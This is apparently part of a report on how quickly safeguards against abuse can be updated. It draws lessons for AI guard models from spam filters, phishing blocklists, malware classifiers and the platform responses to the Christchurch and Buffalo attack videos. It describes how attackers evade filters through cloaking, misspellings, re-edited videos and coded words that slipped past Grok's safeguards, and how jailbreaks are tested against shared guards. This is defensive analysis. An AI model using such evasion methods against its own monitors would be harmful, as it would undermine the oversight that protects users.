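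Withdrawing the update didn't repair computers that had already crashed, so Microsoft had to publish instructions for fixing them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back in contact with CrowdStrike. An AI company can restore the old version itself if its guard runs on its own servers, but it is closer to CrowdStrike's situation if customers download and run the guard themselves.

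Staged release can be fast. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* describes how the company updates the detection rules in Defender, its security product, up to several times a day. Microsoft tests the rules on internal devices first, then releases them gradually. It also keeps them out of the kernel, so a bad rule is unlikely to crash the computer. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says that security companies in its partner program must now release updates gradually too.

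Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had two similar failures in late 2025. The first, on November 18, is especially relevant to AI guards because it began with an automatic update to a classifier that detects bots. It disrupted the network for over two hours. The second happened while engineers were rushing to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They released the main change gradually but switched off an internal testing tool through a system that reached every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025). That exposed an old bug, and sites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for 25 minutes.

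Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that most such changes now go out gradually, with automatic rollback. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one. If there is no old file, it either lets traffic through unchecked or blocks it, depending on the product. An AI company also has to choose between letting requests through and blocking them when a safeguard stops working. Blocking everything seems right if the safeguard covers questions about dangerous viruses, but hard to justify if it covers gambling.

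### Edits to written instructions can fail too

A new clause in a guard's policy is also data rather than code, and it can reach every user at once. The public examples of sudden failure involve instructions to main models, but the mechanism is the same for guard policies.

On April 16, 2026, after several weeks of internal testing had found no problems, Anthropic added an instruction to its programming tool, Claude Code, that limited the length of the model's messages. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company later investigated complaints about the tool by removing instructions one line at a time and running a broader set of tests. One test showed that the length limit had cut performance by 3%, and Anthropic removed it on April 20. The company now runs broad tests on every change to these instructions and gradually releases any change that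 might make the model less capable.

Discarded instructions can also cause trouble if a code update accidentally restores them, as happened with Grok in July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X.

A policy edit therefore needs the same tests as a retrained guard, particularly since Weng and colleagues found that moving a policy's exceptions can change verdicts. For these tests, a reasoning guard that takes 792 milliseconds per request could recheck 50,000 stored requests in about 11 hours on one processor, or under an hour and a half on eight. A large service could then run a silent trial for an hour and release the edit in hourly stages, all within a day.

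### Customers who stay on an old version

Even after full release, some customers don't get the fix because they have pinned an older version instead of updating automatically. They have good reason to, since an unexpected change in a guard can break a working product. But pinning leaves their users exposed, for almost four months with Google's "Stable" setting. Microsoft lets Defender customers install the daily updates less often on critical servers, which are probably the machines that attackers most want to reach.

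If 80% of users get a fix within a day and the other 20% wait 30 days, the average delay is almost a week. Attackers who notice that some products are still unprotected can move to those.

A provider could let customers pin the learned model but send urgent signatures to everyone. CrowdStrike did roughly this until July 2024, when a faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers, so the signatures would need their own staged release.

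## What do spam, phishing and malware show about the race?

AI companies have been updating safeguards for only a few years, but email providers and antivirus companies have done similar work for decades. Researchers have timed some of it. In 2009, an experimental system could build a filter for a new batch of spam within minutes. In 2018 and 2019, security organizations took about nine hours on average to detect a phishing site (a fake website that steals passwords), and most of its victims had visited it by then. In 2007, antivirus programs took an average of 48 days to recognize new malware.

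### Spam rules that wore out

Early spam filters used hand-written rules. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham describes spending about six months writing such rules. Blocking every message that contained the word "click" would have caught 79.7% of his spam, along with 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

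Rules also go out of date. The free spam filter SpamAssassin adds to a message's score for each rule the message matches, and usually counts the message as spam if it scores more than 5. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran six releases of the filter, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010, and recorded which release matched the most rules for each message. The January 2007 release was the best match for over 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

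Every SpamAssassin release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out. The developers were writing rules for spam they had already seen, and spammers changed their methods soon after each release. The January 2007 release added 367 rules and dropped 231. The study doesn't show how much spam got through, because it compares releases only with each other and leaves out the blocklists that SpamAssassin also uses.

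Some tricks stayed in use after filters began checking for them. Spammers put illegal characters in subject lines more often after SpamAssassin added a rule against it in 2003, and the practice declined only after 2008. Old tricks may also have come back. In 2010, SpamAssassin's 2007 release became the best match for a growing share of spam, and Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers had noticed that the newer release was worse at detecting some old methods. An AI company that drops old jailbreaks from its training data or tests similarly risks their return.

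### Filters trained on each user's mail

Graham replaced his rules with a statistical filter, known as a Bayesian filter. It started from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. For each word, it calculated the probability that a message containing the word was spam:

*p* = (*b*/*B*) / (*b*/*B* + 2*g*/*G*)

Here *b* and *g* are the number of times the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and *B* and *G* are the number of messages of each type. Doubling *g* makes the filter less likely to block legitimate mail. The filter then took the 15 words in a new message whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5 and combined them:

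*P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ / [*p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₁₅)]

The filter treated a message as spam if *P* was above 0.9. In Graham's mail, "madam" had a probability of 0.99 and "shortest" about 0.05. A message with only those two words would score 0.83 and get through, because the innocent word offsets the suspicious one.

The filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones, though Graham tested it only on his own mail. His *Better Bayesian Filtering* mentions two earlier papers on the idea, both from 1998. The better of their filters caught 92% of spam and wrongly blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail.

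Graham wanted every user to have a "delete as spam" button and a filter trained on their own mail. Such a filter keeps up with some changes automatically. If spammers misspell a word to avoid detection, the misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the original word was. Personal filters are also hard for spammers to test against. The word "Lisp", a programming language, marked a message as legitimate for Graham, but a spammer couldn't know that. By contrast, an AI company usually runs the same guard for many customers, so an attacker can test a jailbreak on one account and then use it from another.

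By August 2003, spammers were designing messages to beat Bayesian filters by adding innocent words or avoiding suspicious ones. Graham reported in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

However, a Bayesian filter can do very badly without relevant examples. In *Botnet Judo*, Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) trained SpamAssassin's Bayesian filter on a general collection of over a thousand recent spam messages, then gave it 5,180 messages from one large spam operation. The filter gave 96% of them a score of zero, meaning "not spam", because they contained none of the words it had learned from the collection.

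### Blocking the sender

Another approach is to ignore the text and block the computers that send spam. Blocklist operators collect the addresses of these computers from user complaints and decoy mailboxes. Mail servers everywhere can then check each incoming message against the list.

According to Pitsillidis and colleagues, these lists worked very well against the badly secured mail servers that spammers had been using. From about 2004, spammers therefore relied on botnets, networks of thousands of hijacked computers under one operator's control. The blocklists had trouble keeping up with so many senders. Spammers also sent spam through services that nobody could block, such as large webmail providers. At one busy mail server in 2009, about 16% of spam came from servers with a good reputation.

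Blocklists of the web addresses in spam could be updated quickly. In a study of the Storm botnet, new addresses appeared on a blocklist an average of 18 minutes after the botnet started using them. But stock market scams often contained no link, and some spammers sent their links through Google or Yahoo.

Defenders can shut down a botnet's servers, which are harder to replace than a message. *Master of Puppets* (2015) analyzes software that academics, internet providers and police obtained from the servers behind Cutwail during a takedown in late 2010. The operation gave researchers a complete view of how the botnet worked, but Cutwail survived, and the paper counts it among the world's largest spam botnets until 2012.

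### Building filters from the spammers' own programs

Pitsillidis and colleagues found a way to see new spam as spammers produced it. Botnet operators send each hijacked computer a template, a form letter with gaps that the computer fills in differently for each message. This variation defeats filters that look for exact copies. But anyone who knows the template can recognize every message made from it. The researchers' system, Judo, works out the template in four steps:

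1. Researchers run captured spam programs on isolated computers and collect the messages that the programs try to send.
2. Judo finds passages of at least six characters that appear in every message. These are probably the fixed parts of the template.
3. It examines the text in each gap and decides whether the template picks from a list of phrases or inserts random characters.
4. It writes a signature that matches all the messages and sends it to mail filters.

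The third step requires enough messages to show that Judo has seen the whole list. Suppose that the rarest phrase so far makes up a share *f* of *m* messages. If the list contained another phrase at least as common, the chance of not having seen it would be at most

[1 − *f*/(1 + *f*)]ᵐ

Judo treats the list as complete when this figure falls below 1%. For a phrase that appears in 5% of messages, the figure is about 9% after 50 messages and 0.8% after 100. If a missed phrase appears later, Judo can add it to the signature in a fraction of a second.

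The researchers tested Judo on four botnets. They built signatures from one hijacked computer's messages and tried them on messages from other computers in the same botnet. The table shows the share of spam missed, depending on how many messages Judo collected before writing each signature.

| Botnet | 50 messages | 100 messages | 500 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xarvester | 0.07% | 0.13% | 1.00% |
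| Mega-D | 0.09% | 0.13% | 0.92% |
| Gheg | 0.88% | 1.13% | 3.56% |
| Rustock | 0.99% | 1.03% | 1.49% |

A signature built from 500 messages is usually more accurate than one built from fewer, but all the spam that arrives before it is ready gets through. Judo therefore stopped more spam when it released a rough signature early and improved it later than when it waited for a better one. This works only if the rough signature rarely blocks legitimate email. Judo's signatures matched none of about a million legitimate emails, although in a separate test some of the signatures for Rustock matched a few. An early version of a guard model might block far more harmless requests, so an AI company can't always release one early and improve it later.

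Judo almost always wrote a signature in less than 10 seconds once it had collected enough messages. Each spam program in two of the botnets sent between 118 and 194 messages a minute, so collecting 100 took less than a minute and collecting 500 took around three or four. But a one-minute delay was "long enough for a very substantial spam campaign", according to the chairman of an industry group against email abuse, quoted in Boing Boing's *Fighting spam with captured botnet hosts* (2010). Mail providers can reduce the damage by holding messages briefly. When the researchers held each message until 500 more had arrived, signatures built from 100 Xarvester messages missed nothing.

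Judo did well on spam that defeated other filters. A commercial filter at the researchers' university caught only 7.5% of a sample of spam from Gheg, because the links went through Google. But a Judo signature works only on spam from the source it was made for, and someone has to capture a copy of each spam program first. The researchers expected spammers to respond by making their programs harder to run in a laboratory, or by giving every hijacked computer a different template.

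### Phishing: most victims come early

*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) followed phishing attacks on customers of one large financial company from October 2018 to September 2019. Many phishing pages load pictures or code from the website of the company they imitate, or send victims there afterward, so the company could see when people visited the fake pages. The study used this data, which covered about 39% of the known phishing sites that imitated the company.

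The researchers counted an attack as detected when its address appeared on a list kept by the company or an industry group. The table shows figures for the average attack.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 hours 42 minutes before detection | First visit by someone other than a victim, probably the attacker testing the site |
| 8 hours 44 minutes before | First victim visits |
| Detection | The site's address appears on a list |
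| 1 hour after | Browser warnings have made the attack about 28% less effective |
| 2 hours after | About 56% less effective |
| 7 hours after | At least 90% less effective |
| 12 hours 26 minutes after | Last victim visits |

The average attack lasted 21 hours from first victim to last, and about 63% of victims had visited before anyone detected it. On average, about 7% of an attack's victims arrived in each hour before detection. The warning then took several more hours to reach people's browsers. These figures are several years old, and browsers may well get warnings faster now.

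Reports from victims came too late to help much. On average, the first report arrived 9.6 hours after the attacker began sending emails, by which time the average attack had already passed its peak.

Nine hours is much longer than the 18 minutes for addresses in Storm's spam. The two studies measured slightly different things, but one likely reason for the gap is that attackers hide phishing sites from the people looking for them. All the sophisticated sites that Oest and colleagues examined used cloaking, which means they showed a harmless page or an error message to visitors that looked like security software. Some also made visitors prove they were human, or created a different address for each visitor so that a reported address would show nothing. When the researchers reported sites themselves, the attackers had often moved to a new address by the time the old one reached the blocklists.

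The largest 10% of campaigns accounted for 89% of victims, so the average campaign is a poor guide to the total damage. A campaign here means a group of attack pages on the same domain, and campaigns lasted an average of 13.6 days. An attacker can keep a campaign going for weeks by replacing pages that last less than a day.

#### Stopping the fraud afterward

Most phishers who steal a password still have to turn it into money. At least 7.4% of the identifiable customers who visited a phishing page later had a fraudulent transaction on their account. The fraud came an average of 5.2 days after the visit, though the fastest attackers took less than an hour.

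The company therefore had much more time to protect accounts than browsers had to block the site. Oest and colleagues gave the company details of tens of thousands of visits so that it could secure the customers' accounts, and the company adopted the system permanently. They don't report how much fraud this prevented.

Some misuse of AI leaves a similar gap. After a chatbot writes a scam message, the scammer still has to find a victim and collect the money, and a bank may stop the payment. The AI company usually can't see these later steps, so it would have to warn someone who can. Other misuse leaves no such gap, as with Grok's public images, which began to do harm as soon as they appeared.

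### Malware: new samples and old signatures

Antivirus programs traditionally recognize malware by signatures, so malware writers release many slightly altered copies. *CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008) cites a Microsoft survey that found more than 45,000 new variants of three types of malware in the second half of 2006, or about 245 a day.

Oberheide and colleagues tested ten antivirus products on malware collected over the year to November 2007. Each product had signatures from the day after the collection ended. The table shows how much of the recent malware they detected.

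| Malware collected within the last | Average of the ten products | Best product | Worst product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 89% | 58% |
| Month | 63% | 84% | 39% |
| Week | 60% | 79% | 40% |

A single antivirus product took an average of 48 days to detect a new threat. Antivirus companies need a sample of a threat before they can write a signature for it, which probably explains much of the delay. Some samples may never reach them.

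Even when antivirus products detect malware, their verdicts can take a long time to agree. Research from the 2010s found that the combined verdicts of many products on a new file took about a year to settle.

#### Checking files in the cloud

Oberheide and colleagues proposed moving most of the work of detecting malware from users' computers to a central service. In their system, CloudAV, a small program on each computer calculates a short fingerprint of every new file and looks up whether the service has already checked that file. If not, the program sends the whole file, and the service checks it with ten antivirus products and two tools that monitor how programs behave.

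The combination detected 98% of the malware in the collection, compared with 83% for a single product. It added little delay because most computers run the same files. In the university computer rooms where the researchers tried it, people ran programs about 20,500 times a day, but only 217 different ones. The service already had a result stored over 99.8% of the time, and a new file took an average of 1.3 seconds to check.

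A central service also shortens the last part of the delay, because users don't have to install new signatures. It can even help people whose computers are already infected. CloudAV records which computer opened which file, so when a signature for a new threat arrives, the service can search its records and warn the owners, which the researchers call retrospective detection. An AI company that keeps past conversations can similarly check them with an updated guard.

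Changing a single byte of a file completely changes its fingerprint. This doesn't let the file through automatically, but the service has to analyze it from scratch. Prompts vary far more than programs do, so an AI company with a list of known prompts could rarely use it to avoid checking a new one. Sending files to a central service also raises privacy concerns, and Oberheide and colleagues thought that many law firms and home users might refuse to do it.

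### Why tests of malware classifiers looked too good

Classifiers can learn to recognize malware that matches no signature, and some researchers reported F1 scores of up to 99. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) retested published classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. Their paper, *TESSERACT*, showed that such high scores depended heavily on unrealistic tests.

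Researchers usually split their samples at random into training and test data. A classifier may therefore train on malware from 2016 and be tested on malware from 2015. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a classifier trained on one member can easily recognize the others. In real use, however, new families appear after training.

When Pendlebury and colleagues trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell sharply.

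| Classifier | F1 score, random split | F1 score, trained on 2014 and tested on 2015–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 91 | 58 |
| MaMaDroid | 83 | 32 |

The researchers set three conditions for a fair test. All the training samples must be older than all the test samples. In each part of the test, malware and harmless apps must come from the same period, because otherwise a classifier can score well by telling old apps from new ones. The share of malware in the test must also be realistic. When they trained Drebin on data that was 90% malware, it scored 94 on a test set that was also 90% malware but only 45 on one that was 10% malware.

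These conditions also apply to guard models. Piet and colleagues' test of a jailbreak detector met the first. Their detector's performance declined much more slowly than the Android classifiers' did, but the test may have been easier because it reused a small set of jailbreaks. Splitting old jailbreaks randomly into training and test sets can show how well a guard recognizes variations on the jailbreaks it was trained on, but not how well it will perform next month.

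#### Measuring and slowing the decline

A single score for two years can hide when a classifier starts to fail. The researchers therefore calculated the F1 score for each month and summarized the results as the "area under time":

AUT = [1/(*N* − 1)] Σ [*F*(*k*) + *F*(*k* + 1)]/2

*F*(*k*) is the score in month *k*, *N* is the number of months, and the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1. If the score falls from 90 to 70 to 50 over three months, the AUT is the average of 80 and 60, which is 70. Over 24 months, Drebin had an AUT of 58, while a deep learning classifier that used the same information about each app had an AUT of 64. Drebin was better for the first few months, so a company that retrained often might still prefer it.

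Retraining every month on newly labeled apps raised Drebin's score from 58 to 82. Labeling everything would be expensive, so the researchers also tried active learning, in which people label only the apps with the least certain classifications.

| Apps labeled over two years | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 32 |
| 709 (1%) | 71 | 46 |
| 3,589 (5%) | 78 | 62 |
| 71,988 (all) | 82 | 68 |

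Labeling 1% of the apps gave Drebin more than half of the benefit of labeling them all. That is about 30 apps a month, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day. For a company with few analysts, choosing the right examples matters more than collecting many.

In practice, the gains would probably be smaller. The experiment took its labels from antivirus verdicts that had already settled. A company retraining on last month's apps would have to use newer, less reliable labels or pay experts to examine each app. Active learning also relies on uncertain classifications, so a guard that used it could easily miss new harms requested in ordinary words.

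Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the work with 259,230 apps covering five years and again found that classifiers need regular retraining. They also tested classifiers for Windows malware and malicious PDF files, and these classifiers' performance declined less over time. How often a classifier needs updating therefore depends a good deal on what it detects, and a company can find out only by testing it on newer data.

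### What language models change

Spammers and malware authors could produce endless variations long before they had language models, but many of those variations had something in common. Judo worked because messages from one template share fixed passages. Pitsillidis and colleagues thought spammers couldn't vary their messages much further, because random letters would put customers off. A language model removes that limit because it can write every message from scratch in good English. Judo can't build a signature if no passage of six characters appears in every message.

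The change is probably smaller for mass phishing. In 2019, one ready-made phishing kit already offered its pages in 14 languages. Language models could make more difference to phishing aimed at particular people, because attackers used to have to spend time writing a convincing personal message. With malware, a model could rewrite how a program works, while older tools mostly disguised the same program. This would make signatures less useful and might also make classifiers go out of date faster.

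Defenders can use the same models to write training examples, as Peng and colleagues did, and attackers can use them to look for a variant that gets through. Attackers need only one such variant, so defenders have to cover the whole range. But defenders can retrain within hours, and attackers then have to start looking again.

### Sharing information

Defenders have shared some kinds of information much more readily than others. Pitsillidis and colleagues observe that blocklists of senders spread quickly, while each organization kept building its own text filters. Sharing examples of spam meant sharing people's mail, which raised privacy and logistical problems. Judo avoided these problems because its examples came from the spammers' programs.

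Sharing a phishing site's web address is often not enough. If the site uses cloaking, the organization that receives the report may see only a harmless page and do nothing. Oest and colleagues recommend that trusted organizations also exchange screenshots and technical details of how a victim reached the page.

Jailbreaks may be easier to share than spam, because the reusable part of a jailbreak usually contains nothing private. Examples of a new harm are harder to share, because they are often ordinary users' requests. Companies could instead share a written description of the harm, and each could use it to draft a policy or generate its own training data.

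### Raising the attacker's costs

Spam survives good filters because sending it costs almost nothing. Graham put the response rate at 15 per million messages at best, compared with 3,000 per million for printed catalogs. One Storm campaign sent almost 350 million messages. At Graham's rate, it would get about 5,250 responses without filters and about 26 if filters stopped 99.5% of the messages. Those 26 responses may still be worth having if sending the messages costs almost nothing, but not if the spammer has to pay for them. Graham hoped that filters would eventually make spam unprofitable. Making messages more expensive to send serves the same goal, and spammers can't avoid the expense by changing a few words.

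The largest phishing campaign in the study by Oest and colleagues ran for 259 days on a single hijacked domain, although people had reported 41 of its web addresses. Defenders blocked only individual addresses, which the attacker could replace in moments. Taking the whole domain offline would have forced the attacker to hijack a new one, but it would also have shut down the legitimate owner's website.

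AI companies face a similar choice. Attackers can reword a prompt with very little effort, and language models have made this even easier. An account is harder to replace if the company has checked the user's identity or payment details, so banning accounts can slow an attacker who already has another jailbreak ready. But identity checks deter legitimate users, and a mistaken ban does more harm than a single blocked request.

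## What does platform moderation show about the race?

Social media platforms can block exact copies of a video almost as soon as they first identify it. Altered copies, misspelled tags and new kinds of abuse are much harder to block, and people produce variants almost immediately after a block appears. After a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Facebook stopped more than 1.2 million uploads of his video in a day, but about 300,000 copies got through. Platforms have reacted faster to some later attacks, but the videos have sometimes still spread widely.

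### Facebook's attack cycle

In *Facebook Immune System* (2011), Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla describe how the company dealt with spam, phishing and fake accounts. They divide the contest with attackers into four phases, which can repeat indefinitely.

| Phase | What is happening | Who wants it to last |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attack works and the platform hasn't noticed | Attacker |
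| Detect | The platform has noticed and is building a response | Attacker |
| Defense | The response works and the attacker hasn't noticed | Platform |
| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around it | Platform |

Update latency is the length of the first two phases, but the last two matter as much. Suppose an attack works for 8 hours in each cycle and the defense then holds for 16, so the attack works a third of the time. Either cutting the 8 hours to 4 or making the defense hold for 32 hours would reduce that to a fifth of the time.

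Facebook tried to make its defenses last by using signals that were hard for attackers to change. Phishers had been sending messages with predictable subject lines from hijacked accounts. When Facebook filtered these messages, the phishers added punctuation and images to disguise the text. Facebook then used reports from recipients and the network addresses the messages came from, which forced the phishers to route them through botnets. That ended this attack, but similar ones continued.

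Speed mattered because attacks on a social network can grow exponentially. Each hijacked account sends the phishing link to its owner's friends, who trust it more than they would an email, and some of them lose their accounts too. In the one attack that Stein and colleagues chart, this growth began within a couple of hours, and Facebook detected the attack in the eighth hour.

They argue that a rough filter now can therefore be better than a good one later. In their example, a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. If the rates apply to the affected users, the earlier filter produces 20 false positives and the later one 1,000.

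The example doesn't carry over well to AI guard models. A guard model usually screens all traffic, so it doesn't make fewer mistakes when the attack is small. A rough filter makes more sense if the company can limit it to suspicious accounts or a narrow topic.

Facebook also changed its software to save time. Engineers used to write new code for each new signal, test it and install it on thousands of machines. The company then created a small programming language in which analysts could write rules and load them without restarting anything. To check a rule, they could leave a small group of users without its protection. If the rule labeled certain friend requests as unwanted, for instance, staff could see how many of those requests the group rejected. An AI company could test a safeguard against spam this way, but hardly one against help with weapons. The paper doesn't measure how much time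 Facebook's changes saved.

#### Hiding the response

An attacker who doesn't know about a block has no reason to change anything. Facebook therefore hid suspected phishers' messages from everyone except the phishers themselves.

Hiding detection from users is harder for a chatbot, because the person making the request also reads the answer. Fable 5, for example, tells users when its classifier has blocked a request. A company could quietly give worse answers instead, but that would mislead every harmless user flagged by mistake. Those users would also have no reason to complain, and complaints are the main way a company learns about false positives. Hiding the reason for an account ban seems easier to defend, since the user at least knows about the ban and can appeal.

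### Banned tags and misspellings

In February 2012, a widely read article described blogs that encouraged extreme thinness. By May, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr had all announced plans to limit content promoting eating disorders. Instagram blocked searches for some of the tags people used to find it.

Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech later examined about 2.5 million of these posts from 2011 to 2014. People used the moderated tags less, but they created hundreds of variants of 17 of them, an average of about 40 each. The study, *#thyghgapp*, is named after one variant, a misspelling of "thigh gap". Posts with the variants got 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the original tags. Posts with variants also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram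 Doesn’t Help* (2016).

That article's full title says the ban made things worse, which goes further than the evidence. The people who learned the misspellings may have been the most committed members all along, and others may have left when the usual tags stopped working. The figures do show that the ban failed to reach the people who probably most needed help.

The variants also kept changing. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, studied more than two million Instagram posts and found that unusual spellings became more common over time and moved further from the original word. In the paper's title, the second tag is one letter away from "anorexia" and the third is two. Newcomers used the most extreme spellings, so misspelling was partly a way to show that they belonged to the group. People might therefore keep misspelling tags even if a platform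 stopped blocking them.

Automatically blocking similar spellings is a quick fix, but it causes false positives, especially with short words. A filter that blocked every word one letter away from "thin" would also block "then" and "chin". Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and giving anyone who selected one links to organizations that can help. Instagram could also suggest tags about recovery. Leaving the tags searchable would give people less reason to invent new spellings and would keep the posts where the platform can find them, but it would also leave harmful material easy to reach.

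More recent coded language often replaces the whole word. On TikTok and elsewhere, people write "unalive" instead of "kill" or "suicide", a practice known as algospeak. Many of them are discussing suicide prevention or their own grief and believe a filter would hide the usual word. If a platform blocks the substitute, it silences these people too, and they soon switch to another word.

A language model can often work out a code word from its context, which a blocklist can't do. But a guard trained last year may not recognize a word coined last week. A guard that reads a written policy is easier to update, because staff can add the word and its meaning to the policy. They still have to notice the word first, and innocent-sounding words are easy to overlook. xAI blamed requests that used such words for some of the images that got past Grok's safeguards.

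### The Christchurch video

On March 15, 2019, the Christchurch gunman killed 51 people and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) is the company's account of how the video spread. The 17-minute live broadcast got fewer than 200 views, and the first report came 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, by which time it had about 4,000 views. But someone on the message board 8chan had already posted a link to a copy.

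Two of Facebook's safeguards had failed. Rosen explains in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that the company's AI needed many thousands of examples to learn a type of content, and videos like this were too rare. Making the AI more sensitive could have flagged thousands of video game streams, and reviewers might then have missed a real attack among them. Facebook also prioritized reports about recently ended broadcasts only if they were reported for suicide. The people who reported this video chose other reasons, so their reports went through slower procedures.

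Facebook then made a hash of the video, a digital fingerprint that it could compare with new uploads. Unlike the fingerprints in antivirus systems, those for videos can match a copy that only looks similar. In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, four-fifths of which it blocked before anyone could see them. The total leaves out copies that Facebook never found, so the true share it blocked must have been lower.

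The copies that got through were often too different from the original to be matched. A core group of people kept editing the video and uploading it again to evade detection. Many others altered it by accident, such as by filming a television screen with a phone. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began matching the soundtrack as well. It could respond within a day partly because it was already developing an experimental audio-matching tool.

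Facebook also simplified the decision by banning the video everywhere, even in excerpts from news reports or in posts condemning the attack. Its software then only had to recognize the video, not judge why someone had shared it. A guard that screens questions about biology has no rule that simple.

Facebook eventually removed 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack, but copies of the video were still on the site a year later, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*.

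### Shared fingerprints

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a database where its members share fingerprints, so a fingerprint made by one company can protect the users of another. Facebook added fingerprints of more than 800 versions of the Christchurch video. The fingerprints don't contain the video or any data about users, so sharing them avoids the privacy problem that kept email providers from sharing samples of spam.

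After Christchurch, GIFCT's members also wrote a crisis procedure, the Content Incident Protocol. GIFCT can activate it when an attacker's video appears on a member's platform. Activation alerts all members and the government concerned, and lets members share fingerprints of the footage. New Zealand and France launched a broader agreement between governments and companies, the Christchurch Call.

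GIFCT first used the finished protocol in October 2019, when a gunman attacked a synagogue and a kebab shop in Halle, Germany. According to GIFCT (2019), its members started communicating at about 5 a.m. Pacific time, learned of the attacker's video at 9:15 and activated the protocol at 10:09. They shared fingerprints of 36 distinct videos, far fewer than after Christchurch.

### Did the response get faster?

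The attack in Buffalo, New York, on May 14, 2022, is a good test because the gunman copied the Christchurch attack. He killed ten people at a supermarket and broadcast the shooting on Twitch, a streaming service. Twitch ended the broadcast within two minutes of the first shots, whereas the Christchurch broadcast ran to its end. According to Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), 28 or fewer people watched any of it live. But someone saved a copy, and millions of people later saw the footage.

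The shooting began at about 2:30 p.m. local time, and GIFCT activated its protocol at 4:52 p.m. By the following evening, members had added about 130 distinct videos and 740 distinct images to the database, according to GIFCT (2022). The total of 870 isn't directly comparable with the 800 from Christchurch, which were all videos.

The fingerprints also couldn't match links to the video, and Facebook told Ofcom that its users had mostly shared links to copies on other sites. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022), a review of the Buffalo response, says that GIFCT had announced in 2021 that it would add links and PDFs of attackers' manifestos to the database. Neither addition was ready when the attack happened. Members could share a new fingerprint as soon as the protocol was active, but extending the database to a new type of content had already taken months.

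Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online* quotes Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who called the platforms "widely unsuccessful" at stopping new uploads. Ofcom, by contrast, says the industry's joint efforts have had a notable effect since Christchurch. But it also concludes that the industry's response seems to have had very little to do with how far a given video spread. GIFCT activated the same protocol for a shooting in Memphis in September 2022, and that footage spread much less. Ofcom attributes the difference to the far-right supporters who promoted the Buffalo video.

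Ofcom's comparison shows that motivated people can overcome a response, but it can't show that the response was useless, because the Buffalo video might have spread even further without the protocol. Demand also varies widely between attacks. GIFCT (2023) reports that after a shooting in Louisville, Kentucky, in April 2023, members added only three fingerprints, all of one video.

The response took longer in a more recent case. On May 18, 2026, two teenagers who named the Christchurch gunman as a model killed three people at a San Diego mosque. Police learned of the attack around midday (Jones, Tamsut and Camino Gonzalez, *Updates*, 2026). GIFCT (2026) says it activated its procedure at 11:18 a.m. Eastern time the next day, about 20 hours later. Members were already in contact by then, and the footage may have taken time to surface, so the delay doesn't prove that anyone was slow. Members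 added about 110 distinct items. Prosecutors have since charged a 17-year-old girl, who recorded the livestream, with murder by aiding and abetting (Associated Press, *Teen charged for recording livestream of San Diego mosque shooting*, 2026).

| Attack | Formal activation | Distinct items shared |
|---|---|---|
| Halle, 2019 | 54 minutes after GIFCT learned of the video | 36 videos |
| Buffalo, 2022 | About 2 hours 20 minutes after the shooting began | 130 videos, 740 images |
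| San Diego, 2026 | About 20 hours after police learned of the attack | 110 items |

These delays have different starting points, so they can't be read as a trend. GIFCT activated the protocol for Halle more than five hours after the first messages between its members. The public record does show that the live broadcast ended much sooner in Buffalo than in Christchurch, but there is no similar evidence that platforms have become faster at stopping the copies.

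Platforms have had more practice at responding to attacks recently. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 10 activations for attackers' own footage or similar material in 2026, up to November, compared with 12 under the closest earlier categories from March 2019 to August 2025. GIFCT redefined its categories in September 2025, so some of the increase may be due to the new definitions.

### Copies that never went away

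Fingerprints are useful only if a platform keeps checking for them. *Digital Threat Report*, Squire's study for the Southern Poverty Law Center, used commercial matching software to search more than 20 platforms for videos of the Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo attacks. It found at least 15,000 examples, most posted on the day of the attack or soon after. Dozens were still available years later, and many were unedited copies that a fingerprint should catch.

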